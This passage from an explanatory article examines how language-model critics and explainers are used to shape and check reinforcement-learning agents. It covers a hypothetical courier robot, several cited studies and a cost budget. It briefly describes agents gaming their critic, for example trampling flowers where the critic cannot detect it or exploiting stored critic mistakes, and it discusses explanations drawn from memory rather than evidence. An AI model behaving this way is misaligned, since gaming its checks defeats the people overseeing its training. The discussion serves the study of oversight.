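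In StarCraft II battles, GPT-4o could identify the agent's action from 76.4% of the resulting explanations. The figure was 58.2% when the explanation model had only learned to imitate sample explanations, and 64.0% when the readers' estimates were used directly as rewards. Hiding any explicit mention of the action lowered the best result only to 74.3%, so the explanations also contained other information that helped identify the action.

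Yang and colleagues also tested these explanations on 45 people, who identified the right answer 89.2% of the time, compared with 63.5% and 59.1% for explanations from two other training methods. But the explanations were about maths questions, not about a game-playing agent. A clear solution to a maths problem leads the reader to the right answer whether or not the agent reached it the same way.

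The training method has this weakness too, because it rewards explanations that point to the right action even when the reason they give is wrong. The courier's explainer would get the same reward for "it turns left to avoid the tulips" as for "it turns left to stay out of that corner".

### Explanations drawn from memory

A language model may have learned a lot about a popular test environment in training, and could explain an agent's failure from that knowledge instead of from the record. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* with 44 failed landings in Lunar Lander, a well-known spacecraft simulation. They asked three language models to explain each failure, once with the environment named and once with its name removed and the sensor readings in reverse order.

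With the environment disguised, explanations by GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, while DeepSeek-R1's became more correct. GPT-5's and Llama 3.2's scores for qualities such as helpfulness stayed level or rose. The researchers take this as a sign that these two models relied more on memory. But the disguise also removed information that an explainer could legitimately use, so the task may simply have become harder. The differences were modest, and GPT-5 scored the explanations, with one of the researchers checking its judgements.

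This matters especially for unusual agents. A language model that knows what a lander, a rescuer or a courier normally tries to do can write a convincing account of an agent that has learned something else. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no post-hoc method guarantees a true account of how the agent decides, but they argue that an explanation can still be useful if it roughly captures the agent's behaviour, much as people predict a pet's behaviour without knowing how its brain works. That standard is reasonable for everyday use, but the courier's owner needs to know what it will do in a garden it has never seen.

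### What the critic's notes show

The critic's notes avoid some of these problems because they aren't meant to explain the policy. A complete entry would give the attempt, the step, the fault and the number of points deducted. If the program applied the deduction, the entry accurately records the training signal, even if the critic was wrong about the tulips.

The notes don't show that the penalty changed the policy. Complaints about trampled tulips may stop because the robot now avoids the tulips, or because it tramples them where the critic doesn't detect it. Even if the trampling has stopped, something other than the penalty may be the cause. In the driving experiment, for example, the car became slower and safer with more training even without a language model.

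The notes also don't show that the robot learned the reason written in them. Suppose the flower bed was in the same corner of the garden throughout training. "Don't trample flowers" and "avoid that corner" would then lead to the same trips, the same 2 points per delivery and the same absence of penalties, so training would not favour either rule. The critic may have written "tulips" many times, but a small network that receives only the deductions gets none of the critic's text as input.

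The two rules lead to different behaviour only when the garden changes:

| Test garden | A robot that avoids flowers | A robot that avoids the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | Takes the long route | Takes the long route |
| Flower bed replaced by gravel | Can take the short route | Takes the long route |
| Flower bed moved onto the long route | Takes the short route | Drives over the flowers |

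Moving the bed is more informative than putting gravel in the corner, because a robot that does avoid flowers might still take the long route it learned in training when the corner holds only gravel. The owner should try several new layouts, since a robot trained in only one garden may behave oddly in another for unrelated reasons. The same kind of test showed that the mouse had learned to run to the upper right instead of to the cheese.

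To find out whether the penalty caused the change, the owner can train more robots without the critic, using the same starting parameters, settings and number of attempts. If they also learn to go round the flowers, perhaps because soft soil slows them down, the penalty wasn't needed. Results vary by chance, so each version needs several training runs. If the critic normally screens the robot's actions, the owner should also switch it off during the final tests, because otherwise they measure the robot and critic together.

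A post-hoc explanation can fail in the same way as the notes. If every recorded trip comes from the original garden, "Flowers ahead?" and "In the corner?" always have the same answer. A decision tree can then reproduce the robot's recorded choices perfectly with either question, and the language model will explain whichever one the tree contains. Distinguishing between the two would require records from new layouts.

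### Putting criticism to use

Some systems produce criticism that can be acted on and checked. *LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, May 2026) uses criticism to choose reward settings for teams of simulated agents that gather food together. A critic model reads the team's results and a summary of its behaviour, such as how often the agents failed to pick up food or crowded around the same item. It then writes a "guidance card" that lists the likely problems, the evidence for them and the risks of changing the reward. A second language model uses the card to propose new settings for how much extra reward the agents get for actions such as exploring or approaching food.

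The program tests each proposal before adopting it. It briefly trains several copies of the partly trained team, one with the current reward settings and the others with different proposed settings. In one run, after a million steps, the best proposal scored 0.383 and the unchanged copy scored 0.216, so the program adopted the proposal. Half a million steps later, the best proposal scored 0.767 and the unchanged copy scored 0.765, and the program kept the existing settings.

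These trials test whether a new reward helps, which the critic's text can't establish. They don't confirm the diagnosis, because a setting may help for a reason that isn't on the card. There is some evidence that the separate diagnosis was useful. In one task, the average return over training was 0.32 with the two models and 0.26 when a single model did both jobs, although the best returns were nearly the same. The researchers didn't study whether people could use the cards, but an owner could read them to see why the reward had changed.

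OpenAI built CriticGPT, which it described in 2024, to write critiques that would help the people who rated ChatGPT's answers for training. According to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, reviewers who started from these critiques wrote more comprehensive code reviews than reviewers working alone. Reviewers using the critiques reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the model alone, but more than people working alone. For code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

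OpenAI also ran CriticGPT, without the search step that normally selects its critiques, on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave such answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. CriticGPT helped reviewers find missed errors, but about three-quarters of its reports did not reveal a serious one.

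The researchers did not test whether this made the final model better, because running the whole process with and without the critic was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve training. They also warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own into people's ratings. Later work has tested the effect on the learner more directly. For example, ECHO (2026) rewards its critic for how much a retry improves, with no human reviewer. The power-grid study kept a human expert to correct doubtful scores.

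### Reading the notes and the explanation together

The notes list what the robot was penalised for, and the explanation is meant to describe what the robot does now and why. The owner can use each to check the other. It is best if a model that hasn't seen the notes writes the explanation, since one that has might just repeat them.

Suppose the notes are mostly about tulips and the explanation is that the robot avoids flowers. The agreement is encouraging, but both texts would read the same if the robot had learned to avoid the corner. A tool like TalkToAgent's could estimate whether the robot's turn depends more on its flower sensor or on its position. If position matters more, the owner should move the flower bed and see whether the robot still avoids the corner.

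If the robot then drives over the flowers, the notes can help explain why. They would show that every penalty for trampling came from the same corner, so the robot never had to distinguish the flowers from their location. The owner could then retrain it with flower beds in many places.

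## What does each route cost?

Retraining the courier with flower beds in many places would mean paying for the critic again. The cost depends mainly on how often the training program calls the language model and how much text each call contains.

### One budget for all four routes

In this illustrative budget, an agent trains for 10 million steps, split into 50,000 attempts of 200 steps each. Judging one step takes 600 tokens, including the verdict. Reviewing a whole attempt takes 4,000 tokens, comparing two recordings takes 1,200, and writing one summary of the finished agent takes 20,000.

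OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, a model from November 2026, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to TrustList's software directory listing, *GPT-6.2 Sol*. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, costs $0.10 and $0.50, according to Franzen (2026), *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*. If nine-tenths of the tokens are input, a million tokens cost $2.80 with Sol and $0.14 with Luna.

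| Use of the language model | Calls | Tokens | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-loop critique of every step | 10 million | 6 billion | $16,800 | $840 |
| In-loop critique, once per attempt | 50,000 | 200 million | $560 | $28 |
| Labels for a reward model | 100,000 | 120 million | $336 | $17 |
| Post-hoc summaries | 100 | 2 million | $5.60 | $0.28 |
| Policy prompting, per million actions | 1 million | 600 million | $1,680 | $84 |

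Reviewing each attempt once uses a thirtieth as many tokens as reviewing each step, but only because the record has room for fewer than 20 tokens per step, enough for a position and an action. If the critic needs a full description of every step, the total returns to about 6 billion tokens.

The reward model is slightly cheaper than either critic here. Asking about each pair in both orders, as Nait El Barj and Sautory did, would double the tokens used for labelling to 240 million, as would collecting a second batch of comparisons once the agent behaves differently. After labelling, a small network can score all 10 million steps with little compute.

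Policy prompting needs no training, so it avoids the 10 million steps of practice. But it uses more tokens than the once-per-attempt critic's 200 million after about 333,000 actions, or 1,667 trips of 200 steps. A robot that makes 20 such trips a day reaches that total in 12 weeks, and a fleet of 100 robots reaches it in less than a day. A trained policy can work without the language model, as the cyber-defence agent did.

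These costs assume short verdicts, but according to TrustList, users can't switch off GPT-6.2 Sol's reasoning, which counts as output. With 500 tokens of reasoning per call, the step-by-step critic would cost $66,800 instead of $16,800, and the once-per-attempt critic would cost $810 instead of $560.

Prices are also falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $16,800 would fall to about $1,300 in a year. Their estimate comes from tests of maths, science and games, so it may not hold exactly for criticism. The decline also slows, from 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new to 32% two years later. An owner who always buys the strongest model may save nothing. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price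 of running such models rises 3- to 18-fold a year as they get bigger and reason more.

### What the token count leaves out

The first omission is the time spent waiting for the critic. If each verdict takes one second, 10 million verdicts take 116 days when run one after another, or 28 hours when run 100 at a time. If each whole-attempt review takes five seconds, the 50,000 reviews take about three days when run one after another, or 42 minutes when run 100 at a time.

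Without fast hardware, a method can be too slow to use. Hounwanou and colleagues switched off their shaping because their model took about 52 seconds per call. At two ratings per step, one run of 30,000 steps would have taken five weeks. A monitor that reads the agent's internal activity can be much faster. The one for the coding agent added only 0.1 to 0.7 seconds per training step.

OpenAI halves the price of GPT-6.2 Sol for batches of requests that can wait. This discount suits labelling and post-hoc summaries better than an in-loop critic, because the next update has to wait for the critic's verdicts.

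Extra attempts can take more time and compute than the criticism. Retrying every attempt once raises 10 million steps to 20 million. PROVER needed 16 partial attempts to test a single segment. A fast simulator may run the extra attempts quickly, but a real courier has to drive every trip. If the learner is a language model that uses 600 tokens per step, its original attempts use 6 billion tokens and the retries use another 6 billion, compared with 200 million for the critic.

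Human checking can also cost more than running the critic. Estimating the critic's error rates from 200 attempts takes 10 hours at three minutes per attempt. At $40 an hour, doing this five times during training costs $2,000, more than three times the $560 for the critic.

### Fewer and cheaper calls

One way to save is to call the critic only where it is likely to help. Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, weigh the price of each call against its expected benefit. If a call costs c, the critic corrects a mistake with probability ρ, and a correction is worth γ, the call pays off when

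$$\Pr(\text{mistake}) > \frac{c}{\rho\,\gamma}$$

If asking the critic is equivalent to losing 0.1 points, the critic corrects half of all mistakes, and each correction gains 2 points, the agent should ask whenever its chance of a mistake exceeds 10%.

The agent can't observe that chance directly, so their method, SAG, uses the agent's uncertainty instead. SAG scores how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the possible actions, from 0 to 1, and adds 1 if the top two are almost tied. If the total is above a threshold, the critic suggests an action. On the household tasks of AlfWorld, SAG raised success from 24.6% to 78.3% while using about as many tokens as a standard prompted agent. Part of that gain may come from regularly retraining the model on its own successful attempts. A 7-billion-parameter agent with a 3-billion-parameter critic did about as well as a 14-billion-parameter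 agent alone.

SAG's critic gives advice while the agent acts, and the same uncertainty filter could fail badly if the critic gave penalties instead. A courier that has learned to cross the flower bed with probability 0.99 has an uncertainty of only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the filter would stop calling the critic at the step that needs a penalty. Filtering by uncertainty is useful for catching mistakes when the agent is unsure, but it misses faults that the reward has taught the agent to commit confidently.

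Random sampling avoids this problem. If the program reviews a tenth of the attempts, the once-per-attempt critic needs 20 million tokens instead of 200 million. The chances of a correct flag and of a false alarm both fall to a tenth of what they were, so the penalty weight λ has to be ten times as large. With the better of the courier's two critics, the workable range for λ moves from 3.75–20 to 37.5–200. Rare, large penalties make the updates noisier.

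In GRPO, having the critic review only one in ten groups of attempts can fail completely. Crossing the flowers still scores best in the other nine groups, and their updates outweigh those from the reviewed group. Raising λ can't make up for this, because GRPO normalises each group separately.

Storing judgements saves even more tokens when situations repeat. A garden of 500 squares with four directions of travel has only 2,000 combinations of place and action. Judging each one once takes 1.2 million tokens instead of 6 billion, and a person could check the whole list. But a stored mistake recurs every time, so the agent can learn to exploit it. The list also goes out of date when someone moves the flowers, and it is little use with camera images, which rarely repeat exactly. Hounwanou and colleagues stored plans instead of judgements, keeping one per task and revising it every 1,000 steps,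 which took about 30 calls per run.

The simplest way to save money is to use a smaller critic. Three votes from Luna on every attempt would cost $84, less than a sixth of the cost of one verdict from Sol on each. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the error rates, but PROVER's tests showed that the larger critic isn't always better.

### A critic in place of an expensive test

When checking the agent's work uses most of the resources, a critic can reduce the total needed. RLAC's critic, for example, cut the number of checks on biographies by a factor of 5.7. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to agents that improve machine-learning programs. Such an agent proposes a change, and the only sure way to find out whether it helps is to train and test the changed program. The critic reads neutral summaries of the old and new versions and predicts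 whether the new one will score higher, the same or lower.

The researchers trained two critics, with 9 and 35 billion parameters, on proposals whose real results they knew. The critics first learned to imitate critiques by Gemini 3.1 Pro, then trained with GRPO using a reward for correct verdicts. Each critic had to compare the two versions on a list of criteria for the task before giving a verdict. With this list, GRPO raised the smaller critic's accuracy from 55.6% to 60.7%. When that critic could reason freely instead, GRPO lowered its accuracy from 54.6% to 40.3%, as the critic drifted into short analyses and superficial shortcuts.

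The larger critic reached 63.3% and Gemini 46.6%. The comparison is biased against Gemini, because it had already got about two-thirds of the test cases wrong in all eight attempts during data collection. On the remaining third, Gemini was right 72.4% of the time, slightly more often than either trained critic.

A more practical test used the critics to choose which ideas to try, with 30 real tests per task. Gemini proposed 16 ideas at a time, and only the critic's top choice was tested. The average score was 38.8 without a critic, 39.9 with Gemini as the critic, and 41.5 and 41.4 with the trained critics. About half of the smaller critic's gain over no critic came from tasks on language models, where the same model without critic training did just as well (32.5 against 32.6).

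Each real test also gave the critic a new result to learn from, so updating it required no extra tests. On four tasks, updating the critics by self-distillation, in which the teacher sees the measured scores, improved the final program in all eight comparisons, while updating them by GRPO helped in only four. The researchers suggest that as programs improve and successes become rare, a critic can earn its reward just by predicting failure.

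The critics were then used to train the agent that proposes the ideas. For each idea, the critic wrote 16 critiques. If at least 13 agreed, their verdict became the reward. Otherwise, the program ran the real test. On separate data, this rule sent about 70% of the critic's errors to a real test, so the rest would have entered training as false rewards.

During training, 36.3% of ideas needed a test. A budget of 10,000 tests therefore lasted about 110 training steps, compared with 40 when every idea was tested.

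| Average score over 11 areas | 9 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 18.8 | 18.7 |
| Every idea tested, 40 steps | 19.6 | 19.3 |
| Critic plus tests of doubtful ideas, 110 steps | 25.2 | 24.6 |

At each model size, the agent trained with the critic scored lower than the agent trained on tests alone in four of the 11 areas. With the smaller model, these were robotics (15.9 against 18.8), optimisation (18.1 against 20.0), AI for science and language models. With the larger model, they were language models, classical learning, time series and trustworthy learning, all by less than a point.

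Results for single areas seem noisy. On time series, the critic raised the smaller model's score from 11.9 to 31.0 but slightly lowered the larger model's. Bai and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so the averages are better evidence than the result for any one area.

The number of tests per training step fell by a factor of 2.75, but the researchers caution that this isn't a saving in time or total computation. The critic wrote about 450,000 critiques in each run. Gemini also had to write and summarise a program for every idea, whether or not it was tested.

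The saving also leaves out the tests run to build the critics' training data. Both critics were trained on the same set of about 28,000 tested examples, and the researchers had discarded more than 9,000 others to balance the results. Each critic saved about 18,000 tests over 110 steps, so the two runs together saved about 36,000, roughly as many as it took to build the data.

With those 28,000 extra tests, the agent that tested everything could have trained for nearly 150 steps, but the study doesn't include that comparison. Training a critic like this is more worthwhile for someone who will reuse it in many runs. Even then, its accuracy on new kinds of task would need checking, because the agents in this study trained on the same tasks as their critics.
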